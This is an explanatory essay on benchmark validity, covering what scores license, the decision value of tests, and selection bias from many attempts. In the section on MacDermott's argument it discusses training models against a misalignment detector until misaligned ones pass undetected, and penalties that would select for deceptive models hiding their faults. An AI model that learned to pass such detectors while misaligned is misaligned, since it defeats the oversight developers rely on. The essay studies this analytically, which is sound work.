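# Benchmark validity when a system is optimised for the test or differs from the one deployed

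## What a benchmark score can be used to conclude

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or to judge a single one. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to show that a new method is an improvement, and companies consult them when choosing a product. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the provisions of the EU's AI Act in which benchmarks have a role, including the classification of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. All of these groups use a score to draw a conclusion about a system. That inference becomes doubtful when the developer has optimised the system for the test, or when the system tested differs from the one people use.

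Suppose a software company is considering a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent solves 80% of the tasks on a public benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects. The company must decide whether to let the agent merge changes into the main codebase without human review. What would have to be true for the 80% score to justify allowing this?

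### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, where the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. For the coding agent, the problem is to produce a change that fixes a reported bug, the dataset is several hundred bug reports with the relevant code, and the metric is the share of reports for which the project's automated tests pass after the change.

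What a benchmark score can show depends most on how the data were split. Developers fit a model by adjusting its parameters until its average error on the training data is small. A model can achieve this by memorising, so a low training error is little evidence of how it will perform on new data. Developers therefore often set aside validation data to compare choices that fitting does not settle, such as model size. The test data should play no part in the fitting or in those choices. In the late 1980s, after years in which AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered, DARPA, the US defence research agency, made it a norm to give everyone the same training data and score their systems on data nobody had seen.

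Language models fit the scheme loosely. They train on a large part of the internet, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) points out that evaluators neither know nor control what is in a model's training data.

### From the score to the expected error

A benchmark score is an average over the items in the test. Take a model $f$, evaluation data $D_e$ made up of inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, and a metric $\ell$ that assigns an error to each of the model's answers. The empirical error is

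$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

If $\ell$ is 0 for a solved task and 1 for an unsolved one, the coding agent's empirical error is 0.20. But nobody needs those particular bugs fixed again. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over new tasks from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $(X, Y)$ is a task drawn at random from the distribution that the test items came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions which together suffice for treating the first quantity as an estimate of the second:

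- The evaluation data are independent of the model. This rules out training on them, for example.
- The items are independent samples from one distribution.
- There are enough items for the average to settle near its expected value.

The number of items is the easiest condition to check. If the other conditions hold, a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. On 50 tasks, the interval would be about 69% to 91%. Sampling is harder to check because no direct test of it exists. It mainly limits which tasks the estimate applies to. For example, bug reports from a dozen popular Python projects support a claim about similar reports. If many of the reports come from the same project, they also provide less information than the same number of independent reports would.

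Optimising a model on the test items makes it depend on them, so the law of large numbers no longer ties its test average to its expected error. That law applies to a model that was fixed before the items were drawn. The extreme case of optimisation is a program that stores the answer to every test item and guesses at everything else. Its empirical error is 0, but its expected error may be close to 1. Enlarging the test to ten thousand items does not help if the program stores those answers too.

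Researchers also violate independence, though less harmfully, when they reuse a test for years and adjust their methods to earlier results, a problem known as adaptivity. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this dependence does not always invalidate the estimate, but it may make the error bounds much wider, so that a reliable estimate needs more items. A developer can also optimise for a benchmark without violating independence, by training on material in its format but not on the test items. The score is then a valid estimate of performance on the benchmark's own distribution, but that performance may not carry over to anything else.

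### Validity belongs to the conclusion

To deal with doubts of the latter kind, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from psychological testing, where researchers have long asked what an exam or intelligence test entitles anyone to conclude. They write the general form as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

$M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the inference someone wants to draw from them, and $A$ for the additional assumptions that inference needs. Validity, on this view, is the degree to which the evidence supports $A$, so it is a property of the inference. The same dataset can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all, so whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. In practice, this means stating the intended inference, writing down the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing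 the inference to what the evidence supports.

More ambitious conclusions need more steps of inference. Generalisation, in the narrow sense of the three conditions above, supports conclusions only about new items of the same kind. Extrapolation extends them to other benchmarks and other data. Conceptualisation, as Freiesleben and Zezulka call it, extends them from benchmarks to the task itself, and a decision inference adds a rule for acting on the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of these steps to the spans of a bridge, in which the whole inference can fail if one step fails, even if the others hold.

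People can conclude too much from a benchmark score even when no system has been optimised against the test. In one case study, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds from survey data on 4,242 families. The organisers scored the models on a survey wave that was not yet public, so the models could not have been fitted to the test. Every model did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. These scores support the useful but limited conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. They do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because the survey covered few families relative to the 12,942 features it recorded, later interviews turned up relevant facts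 it had missed, and other studies predicted some adult outcomes considerably better.

### Order, level and the ability named

To work out what a score might still be good for after optimisation, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggests in *Compass and certificate* asking which of three properties still holds: the ordering, the level or the construct. For the coding agent, the ordering is the claim that it is better than its rivals. The level is its 80% score. The construct is the ability that the benchmark's name refers to, such as "software engineering".

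Of the conclusions drawn from benchmark scores, the ranking of models has been the most reliable. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, accuracy fell but the ranking stayed the same. ImageNot was a stricter test. It is a dataset of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. Researchers trained six leading ImageNet-era methods on it from scratch, and the methods ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies, however, shifted a great deal even between similar datasets.

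This is evidence about image classifiers, and I would not stretch it far: no, the caution needs stating in its own terms.

Rankings can be wrong, and the conditions that make them wrong are common with language models. Some developers prepare their models for a test far more than others do, so a worse model may rank higher. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this type can change the order at the top. Small samples can also make rankings unreliable. When the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge redrew their test data at random, the winner for school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

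The link to the named ability is the least examined of the three. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe four levels of measurement: a broad background concept, a precise or "systematized" version of it, the instrument, and the measurements themselves. They argue that AI researchers tend to skip the second level and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For the coding agent, the missing level would be a statement of what good software engineering consists of, written before anyone collected bug reports. Bean and colleagues looked for such statements in a review that, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 on benchmarks in detail. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or none, according to *The Benchmark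 Trap* (2026), and a little under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured the intended concept.

A benchmark may measure what it claims to even if it doesn't define it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of the benchmarks for technical reasons, and grouped the rest by the concept each claims to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark do. But among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between rankings within a concept were often near zero or negative. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed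 with one another. A shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Desai and colleagues' clearest case is BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that merely reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and they acknowledge that safety concepts may have several parts that need not correlate.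 Still, a buyer who treats a rise in BBQ accuracy as a fall in bias is relying on an assumption with evidence against it.

### Guiding research and certifying a system

How much of this matters depends on how the score is used. In 1967 Michael Scriven, a theorist of programme evaluation, distinguished formative evaluation, which people carry out during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, which they carry out at the end to judge whether it works. Koyejo applies the distinction to AI. A team checking whether its latest change helped needs to know whether the score went up or down, and can tolerate drift in its absolute level. Someone who must decide whether a system is ready needs the absolute level to be meaningful. Koyejo therefore claims that a benchmark can guide research without certifying readiness.

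The consequences of a mistake also differ. A development team that follows a misleading score wastes its own training run. When an unready system passes a summative test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can reduce this risk by running a pilot before it commits. Regulators have less room to experiment, and developers will optimise for whatever threshold the rule contains. According to Koyejo, the usual error is to apply a score produced for one use to another without the evidence that the new use requires.

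There is a strong case for using benchmarks formatively, to guide research. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including gaming and poor transfer to real settings, but points out that the field advanced anyway. It did so even though researchers put test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, when statistical theory called for locking them away. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and its rankings largely agreed with ImageNet's. A shared test also removes a source of noise. If every laboratory collected its own items, differences between the collections could easily obscure the differences between models. Anyone who wants to abandon benchmarks should explain what would have served these purposes instead.

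The critics' case is strongest against using benchmark scores for certification. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and concluded that benchmarks are ill-suited to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances that policymakers want. In one study they reviewed, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance dropped by over 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains. Another study examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four supplied scripts for replicating their results. The review collected papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. But anyone relying on a score for certification still has to show that the failure is absent in their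 own case.

Koyejo thinks the two camps mostly talk past each other. That seems right, but one camp still has the stronger case for the software company, because the company's question is summative. Learning that the agent outranks its rivals would help the company choose which agent to try, but not decide whether any of them should merge code that no one has read.

### What the company has to assume

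The inference from 80% to unsupervised merging needs at least the following.

1. Nobody trained the agent on the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, and nobody picked it from many candidates for its score on them.
2. The tasks are numerous enough, and they come from a population that someone can describe.
3. The company's own work resembles that population. Private libraries, old code and vague requests may all be rare in the benchmark.
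4. A change that passes the automated tests is one that a competent maintainer would accept. Tests can miss a security hole, or damage to a feature that no test covers.
5. The agent passed by fixing the bugs, and not through a flaw in the scoring.
6. It behaves in the company's repository as it did under test.
7. The company will run the same model version with the same surrounding software, settings and safeguards.
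8. The agent's failures are rare enough, and easy enough to reverse, over thousands of merges and not just on average over one test.
9. The rule for acting on the score reflects what good and bad merges are worth to the company, and following it has no harmful side effects, such as engineers losing their knowledge of the code.

The last item adapts conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Kane. Kane also asks that a decision rule be fair across the groups it affects. Freiesleben and Zezulka's generalisation conditions cover only the first two items.

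Some evidence could bear on several of these assumptions at once. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, distinguishes content validity, whether a test covers everything it claims to measure, from predictive validity, whether its scores forecast performance in deployment. A record showing that agents with higher scores later caused fewer reverted changes would be evidence of predictive validity. It would be more useful to the company than a second run of the benchmark, because getting 80% again would show only that the measurement is stable.

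Even with a perfect record on the first seven items, the company would have a success rate of 80%. If it merged twenty changes a day without review, four faulty ones would enter the codebase daily. If engineers review each change before merging it, the same score may be ample, because a wrong proposal then takes up only some reading time.

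## How much a test result is worth to a decision

The software company has to decide what its coding agent may do, and a benchmark score helps only if it leads the company to decide better. Decision theory has a measure for this. The decision value of a test is the expected utility of the best action given the result, minus the expected utility of the best action without it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the measure in the 1960s as a way of working out whether a further study is worth paying for. In symbols,

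$$V = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid r]\Big] - \max_a \, \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system (for example, good or bad), $r$ is the test result, $a$ is the action, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the system is in state $s$. The first term averages over the possible results because the result is unknown before the test.

### A release decision in numbers

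A hypothetical developer has a set of candidate systems, of which one in ten is good and the rest are bad. Good systems pass the developer's test 90% of the time, and bad ones 10%. Releasing a good system is worth +10, releasing a bad one −5, and withholding either 0.

Without the test, releasing a candidate has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the developer withholds everything and gets 0. If it tests 100 candidates, nine of the ten good ones pass, and so do nine of the ninety bad ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, and releasing it has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Only one of the 82 that fail is good, so the developer withholds them all. Since 18% of candidates pass, the test is worth 0.18 × 2.5 = 0.45 per candidate, compared with 1 for a test that made no errors.

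It may seem odd that a test with a 10% error rate either way leaves a pass no better than a coin toss. The reason is that bad candidates outnumber good ones nine to one. Bayes' rule shows this most simply in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

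The starting odds that the system is good are 1 to 9. A good system is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass raises the odds to 1 to 1. Release breaks even at a one-third chance that the system is good, or odds of 1 to 2, so a pass has to multiply the starting odds by at least 4.5 to change the decision.

Optimisation lowers that ratio. If good candidates still pass 90% of the time and bad ones pass with probability $b$, releasing every candidate that passes is worth 0.9 − 4.5$b$ per candidate. This value falls from the 0.45 above at $b$ = 10% to zero at $b$ = 20%. Most bad candidates still fail at $b$ = 20%, so a developer who looked only at the failures might think the test was working well.

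### When the same test is worth nothing

A test's worth depends on the cost of a bad release and the share of candidates that are good, as well as on the pass rates. Suppose a bad release costs 10 instead of 5. A candidate that passes still has a 50% chance of being good, but releasing it now has an expected value of zero, so the developer may as well skip the test and withhold everything. Or suppose that 95% of candidates are good. A candidate that fails then still has about a 68% chance of being good, so the developer would release it anyway and the test is again worth nothing.

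Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for a firm that monitors an agent it has already deployed. They define the value of a round of evaluation as the reduction in expected loss when engineers choose repairs after seeing the findings instead of before. If the engineers follow a fixed repair schedule or cannot make repairs, the evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses what it paid for it. More generally, a finding has no value when the best repair is the same whatever the finding, as it is when repairs are free and unlimited and the firm can fix everything. A team that can repair only one of two faults does gain from learning which is worse, and the gain is the difference between the two shortfalls. These results come from a small theoretical model and are not tested by the paper's data, which come from an AI system that conducts job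 interviews.

*From More to Better* (2026) recommends that teams that keep adding evaluations give each one a clear role in a decision. An evaluation of one debugging task may help engineers fix a coding agent but not affect the decision to launch it. Another may serve as a guardrail, where a rare but damaging failure blocks a launch even though average quality has improved. The two uses need different pass marks because a bad result leads to a different action in each.

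The value of a test result also depends on whose gains and losses count. If the developer loses only 1 from a bad release, because most of the damage falls on others, it would release every candidate untested for an expected gain of 0.1. The test is worth 0.71 to the developer because it screens out most of the bad candidates. If the public loses 10 from a bad release, the same test is worth nothing to the public, which would do as well if the developer released nothing. On these numbers, the developer and the public would disagree about whether a pass is a reason to release.

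The value of a test result also depends on what the decision-maker already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about advice from an AI system to a person. Better benchmark scores are evidence that the advice has become more valuable on its own, but someone who has other information needs to know what the advice and that information are worth together. Similarly, the value of a second test depends on how its errors relate to those of the first. If the developer adds a test with the same pass rates and independent errors, a candidate that passes both has a 90% probability of being good, and the pair is worth 0.765 per candidate instead of 0.45. If the second test passes exactly the same bad candidates as the first, it adds nothing.

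### Reading an old meaning into a new pass

All of this assumes that the user knows how often bad candidates pass. But people estimate such rates from earlier systems, and a pass doesn't show whether the rates have changed since.

Suppose the developer trains its candidates on the test until all of them pass. The chance that a passing system is good is then still 10%. A user who knows this ignores the test and releases nothing, for a value of 0. If the user still believes that a pass means a 50% chance of a good system, they release every candidate and lose an average of 3.5 on each, nearly eight times what they used to gain per candidate by using the test.

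| Bad candidates that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is good | Value to a user who knows this | Value to a user who reads every pass as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 25% | 0 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 17% | 0 | −1.35 |
| 100% (and all good ones) | 10% | 0 | −3.50 |

At 15% the misreading does no harm, because releasing on a pass is still the right action. Above 20% the informed user stops using the test, so its value to them never drops below zero. It can drop below zero for the uninformed user, who keeps relying on the test.

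Medical statisticians know this problem from risk scores, which doctors use to decide whom to treat. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains that when a score systematically overestimates risk, treating everyone above the threshold can be worse than treating nobody. This is more likely when the treatment threshold is higher than the overall rate of the disease. In the release decision, the threshold is also higher than the base rate, at one third compared with 10%. Systematic underestimation can instead make using the score worse than treating everyone.

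Some writers call a miscalibrated score "clinically harmful" only if using it does worse than both treating everyone and treating no one. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues think this standard is too lenient, because a score can beat both policies and still do patients much less good than it would after recalibration. Recalibrating an AI test would mean measuring again how often bad systems pass, using systems trained the current way. This requires another way to tell which of those systems are bad, which may be hard to find if the test was the main way of telling.

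### Training against a test or drawing again

The base rate and pass rates in the example come from an argument that Matt MacDermott, an AI alignment researcher, published in March 2025. His "good" candidates are aligned models, meaning roughly models that pursue what their developers intend, and his test is a detector of misalignment. He was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment has only two options: to pause development, which he agrees is implausible, or to train the model against the detector, which he agrees is doomed. MacDermott proposes a third, which is to throw the model away and train another. His argument has these premises:

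1. The developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
2. Among models trained from the list, 90% of the aligned ones and 10% of the misaligned ones pass the test.
3. The test is easy to get round. For any misaligned model that fails, a very small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would give a misaligned model that passes.

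Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. Training changes the weights in small steps, and by the third premise a small step is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. MacDermott therefore expects models that would have been detectably misaligned to become undetectably misaligned, so a pass leaves the estimate at the base rate of 10%. He does not claim to have proved this. The conclusion also assumes that training makes the small change needed to pass rather than the larger one needed to produce an aligned model, and experiments that train on detected failures have had mixed results.

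Suppose the developer keeps the test out of training and runs it once, at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it, picks another idea at random and starts again, stopping at the first pass. The third premise no longer matters, because nothing pushes a failing model towards its passing neighbour. The model that finally passes is a random draw from all the models that would pass, so the premises do imply, by Bayes' rule, that it has a 50% probability of being aligned.

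MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". One stops strangers in the street and asks, and the first person who can translate the phrase probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the question, and the first passer-by gets the translation from a chatbot. Both ask the same question, but only the poster gives people a reason to prepare for it.

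At a pass rate of 18%, a developer who trains a new candidate after each failure needs between five and six training runs on average to get one pass. A release after a pass is worth 2.5, so this procedure is worthwhile only if a run costs less than 0.45, which is the test's decision value per candidate. For a large model, training cost could easily be the binding constraint.

MacDermott also concedes that developers do not work by random redrawing. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest possible score, which raises the separate problem of picking the best of many noisy results. He still thinks ordinary validation is much closer to redrawing than to training on the test, and he points out that overfitting to validation data has been a far smaller problem in practice.

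### Retries that nobody reports

The 50% depends on each new candidate being an independent draw, a premise that deserves more scrutiny than the others. A developer's second attempt usually shares most of its data, code and staff with the first. A commenter on MacDermott's argument expected attempts to be strongly correlated, because many ideas will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard.

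In the extreme case, a developer's candidates are either all good, with a probability of 10%, or all bad, and the test still errs independently on each attempt. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is good is 50%, as before. But suppose the developer keeps testing until something passes and then announces only that its system passed. Bad candidates pass 10% of the time, so the developer will eventually get a pass even if all its candidates are bad. Because a pass is certain either way, the announcement leaves the chance that the system is good at 10%.

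A developer who reports the failures gives the user much more to go on. Each failure is nine times as likely from a bad candidate as from a good one, so it divides the odds by nine, and each pass multiplies them by nine. After two failures and a pass, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 9 = \frac{1}{81},$$

which is a probability of about 1%. The test has done its job in this case, and the result is strong evidence against release. A user who hears only about the final pass, and assumes that it was the first attempt, will believe 50%.

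Even a few hidden attempts can remove most or all of a reported pass's value to the decision. If the developer allows itself up to two tries and reports only whether one of them passed, a reported pass implies a 37% chance that the system is good, and the decision value of the report falls from 0.45 to about 0.14. With up to three tries, the chance is 29%, below the one third that release requires, and the decision value is zero. With no limit on tries, a user who reads the pass as 50% releases every system and loses 3.5 on average, the same as if the developer had trained on the test.

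Real cases probably lie between candidates that are good or bad independently and candidates that are all good or all bad together. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the developer's approach is sound, in which case half its candidates are good, and that otherwise none are. The base rate is still 10%, and a candidate that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. With unlimited unreported retries, that chance falls to 18%. The final pass is therefore some evidence that the candidate is good, but not enough to justify release.

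If a developer's attempts are independent and the user knows the base rate, the number of earlier failures makes no difference. But the user rarely knows how closely the attempts resemble one another, and then cannot tell whether a pass means 50% or 10% unless the report gives the number of attempts.

### Is validation different in kind?

A published reply to MacDermott rejects the sharp line between training on a test and validating with it. According to the reply, the training loss already contains many rough indicators of good behaviour, and almost nothing in it is completely uncorrelated with alignment. The distribution of models that ordinary training produces is therefore not a natural baseline that developers should preserve. On this view, developers must decide how much to train on each indicator and how much to hold it back for validation.

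The reply's central point uses the odds formula from earlier. After the developer has discarded the systems that fail, the odds that a remaining system is good equal the odds among all the systems the training method produces, multiplied by the ratio of pass rates. Training on the test tends to lower the ratio, but it may raise the starting odds. If the starting odds rise by a larger factor than the ratio falls, the developer ends up with better systems by training on the test. The argument that training ruins the test leaves out the change in the starting odds.

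In the invented example, suppose training on the test makes every candidate pass but also raises the share of good ones from 10% to 60%. The test result is now worth nothing, yet each release is worth 4 on average, compared with 2.5 for a system that passed the untouched test. If training runs are cheap and the developer can repeat them as often as it likes, training on the test gives better systems once it raises the share of good ones above 50%. If the developer can afford only one run, the threshold falls to about 36%, because the untouched test would most likely leave it with nothing to release. According to the reply, developers will probably have little patience for discarding expensive runs, which favours training on the test.

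This is a sound argument about how to get a good system, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that the share of good systems is 60%. Every candidate passes the test whether the share is 60% or still 10%, and a developer who wrongly believes it is 60% is back to losing 3.5 per release. The trade can be a good one, but only for a developer with other evidence that it worked, such as a second test that had no influence on the training.

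The reply does accept that an indicator can become worse than useless, when bad systems pass more often than good ones. A penalty for admitting mistakes could have this effect. A well-meaning model with a few faults might go on admitting them while a deceptive one learned to admit nothing, so a developer who chose the model with the fewest admissions would be selecting for deception. The reply also recommends using failures to learn which training ideas are bad and dropping those ideas, which it considers better than simply redrawing. This fits the shared-fate case, where two failures gave more information about the developer's whole approach than about the two discarded systems.

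Another objection concerns the numbers rather than the logic of redrawing. MacDermott grants that aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten, and the tests much weaker. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Even his original test, with its ratio of nine, would raise the chance from 1% to only 8%. At that 1% base rate and the payoffs above, release would break even only if an aligned model were about 50 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one.

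Combining tests is one way to reach such a ratio. Two tests with independent errors and a ratio of nine each multiply the odds by 81, which raises a probability of 1% to 45%. MacDermott suggests that a few decent detectors together might perform as well as one very good one. Independence is again doubtful, because two detectors that rely on the same outward signs of misalignment will tend to miss the same models, and the second then adds little.

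### When practitioners act on a score

People who choose AI systems for a living seldom have these probabilities. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and they included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. The researchers picked out 521 passages from the interviews, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and grouped them by theme without starting from a fixed hypothesis.

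Everyone in the sample used benchmarks to compare models, but far fewer took a score to show that a model was good enough for a purpose. Comparison was often sufficient for research but rarely for product and policy work. One team leader said that a research paper will not get published if its method does not beat the benchmark. A software developer, however, had never seen anyone decide whether to launch based on a benchmark. A research scientist who builds safety benchmarks for a company said that he gets "very nervous" when colleagues propose doing so, because nobody can know in advance how people will use the model.

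Low scores had more influence than high ones, which seldom secured a launch. When a model scored lower than the previous version, engineers looked for a mistake or went back to an earlier model. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

Decision value may explain this, though Hardy and colleagues do not put it in these terms. Suppose that a team continues a project unless something stops it, that half of all candidates are good, and that optimisation has made the test so easy that 99% of good candidates and 60% of bad ones pass. A pass raises the chance that a candidate is good from 50% to only 62%, and the team continues as it would have without the test. A failure lowers that chance to about 2%, and the team stops. With the same payoffs as before, the test is worth 0.95 per candidate, all of it from the failures. A benchmark on which high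 scores have become easy to get can still be useful for catching bad systems, provided that good systems hardly ever fail it.

A benchmark score alone cannot show a buyer whether a model is good enough to use. An engineer who builds benchmarks for industrial customers described a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70% and 80%. Whether a firm should rely on them or wait for 95% or 99% depends on the consequences of errors and on what the firm would do without a model, neither of which the score measures. The alternative might be human lawyers who would score 60%, for example. Another engineer compared benchmarks to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but misleading for comparing people with different builds.

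The study is small, and Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks and referrals. They acknowledge that few of the interviewees had decided against using benchmarks, and that interviewees may describe their own habits flatteringly. They tagged ten interview passages as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, fourteen as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only two as describing a result that had no influence. So not everyone shares the experience of the developer who had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark. The interviews took place two years ago, and they are better evidence of how people reason about scores than of how good today's benchmarks are.

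Most of the product and policy practitioners collected their own evidence in response. Some built internal benchmarks from their own tasks with help from experts in the field, and the engineer with the legal example kept his data private and made sure model providers would not retain or train on it. One company gave up automated scoring and had people examine the outputs, because the differences that mattered to its customers were too subtle. Participants in all three groups wanted human evaluation alongside benchmarks, though many found it expensive. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, find a similar gap among institutions. Many organisations' policies require testing before they rely on an AI system, but few organisations can produce evidence of how the system performs in their own use.

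## Choosing the best scorer from many attempts

A company that builds a private benchmark from its own work, as some of the practitioners in Hardy and colleagues' interviews did, can keep every item out of training. But if it runs dozens of candidates on the benchmark and keeps the highest scorer, that candidate's score will still be too high on average, because the candidate came first partly through luck with those particular items.

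### The best of twenty equal variants

A developer might train 20 variants of the coding agent with different settings, each of which would solve exactly 70% of tasks in the long run. If the developer runs them all on a benchmark of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The highest score is therefore about 73.8%, or 3.8 points too high.

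| Equal variants compared | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark of 2,000 tasks would halve it. But 3.8 points can easily change a ranking. A rival that submits a single agent with a true success rate of 72% would usually finish behind the highest scorer of these 20 variants.

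In practice the errors are not independent, because every variant attempts the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easier or harder than usual, all 20 scores rise or fall. This shared error favours no variant, so picking the highest scorer does not add to it. The excess comes only from the part of the error that differs between variants. If any two variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent errors. Two variants that each solve 70% of the tasks, and get different results on about one task in ten, have a correlation of 0.75, which halves the excess to about 1.9 points.

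Choosing the top scorer is still sensible when the variants really differ. Suppose their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent. The winner of 20 will score about 5.3 points above the average variant, with 2.6 of those points real and 2.7 due to luck. The developer has found a better agent but should not publish its winning score. If it runs the winner on 500 new tasks from the same source, it should expect the score to fall by 2.7 points, and the selection effect will not bias the new score.

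### When earlier scores shape later candidates

In this example, all the variants existed before anyone ran the test. Statisticians can then limit the largest error among *k* candidates by adding up the chances that each score is far off. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single score on *n* items misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of *k* scores does so is at most *k* times as large. Setting that total to 5% gives

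$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

The error is of order √(ln k / n) for k candidates and n test items, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. On 10,000 items, it is 1.4 points for one candidate and 2.3 points for 1,000.

A developer who looks at earlier scores before designing the next candidate loses this protection, because later candidates depend on the test items through those scores. The worst-case error rises to order √(k/n). For *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 2.6 points to 32 points. Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute this widening of error bounds to adaptivity.

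Combining many attempts according to their scores can inflate a benchmark result more than picking the best attempt does. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a benchmark of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores close to 50%, and the best reaches about 51.6%. The attacker then reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, which leaves 1,000 sets that beat chance on these questions by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Submitting the majority answer to each question then scores about 60% on the benchmark, although the same method would score 50% on new questions. The majority vote does better than any single set because it combines the small amount of information about the hidden answers that each score revealed.

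A team may test hundreds of small changes to a model in turn and keep each one that raises the benchmark score. This is similar to picking the best of many sets of random answers, though the team doesn't intend it. Some of the changes it keeps help only on the items in that benchmark, and the final model contains all of them.

### Giving away less with each score

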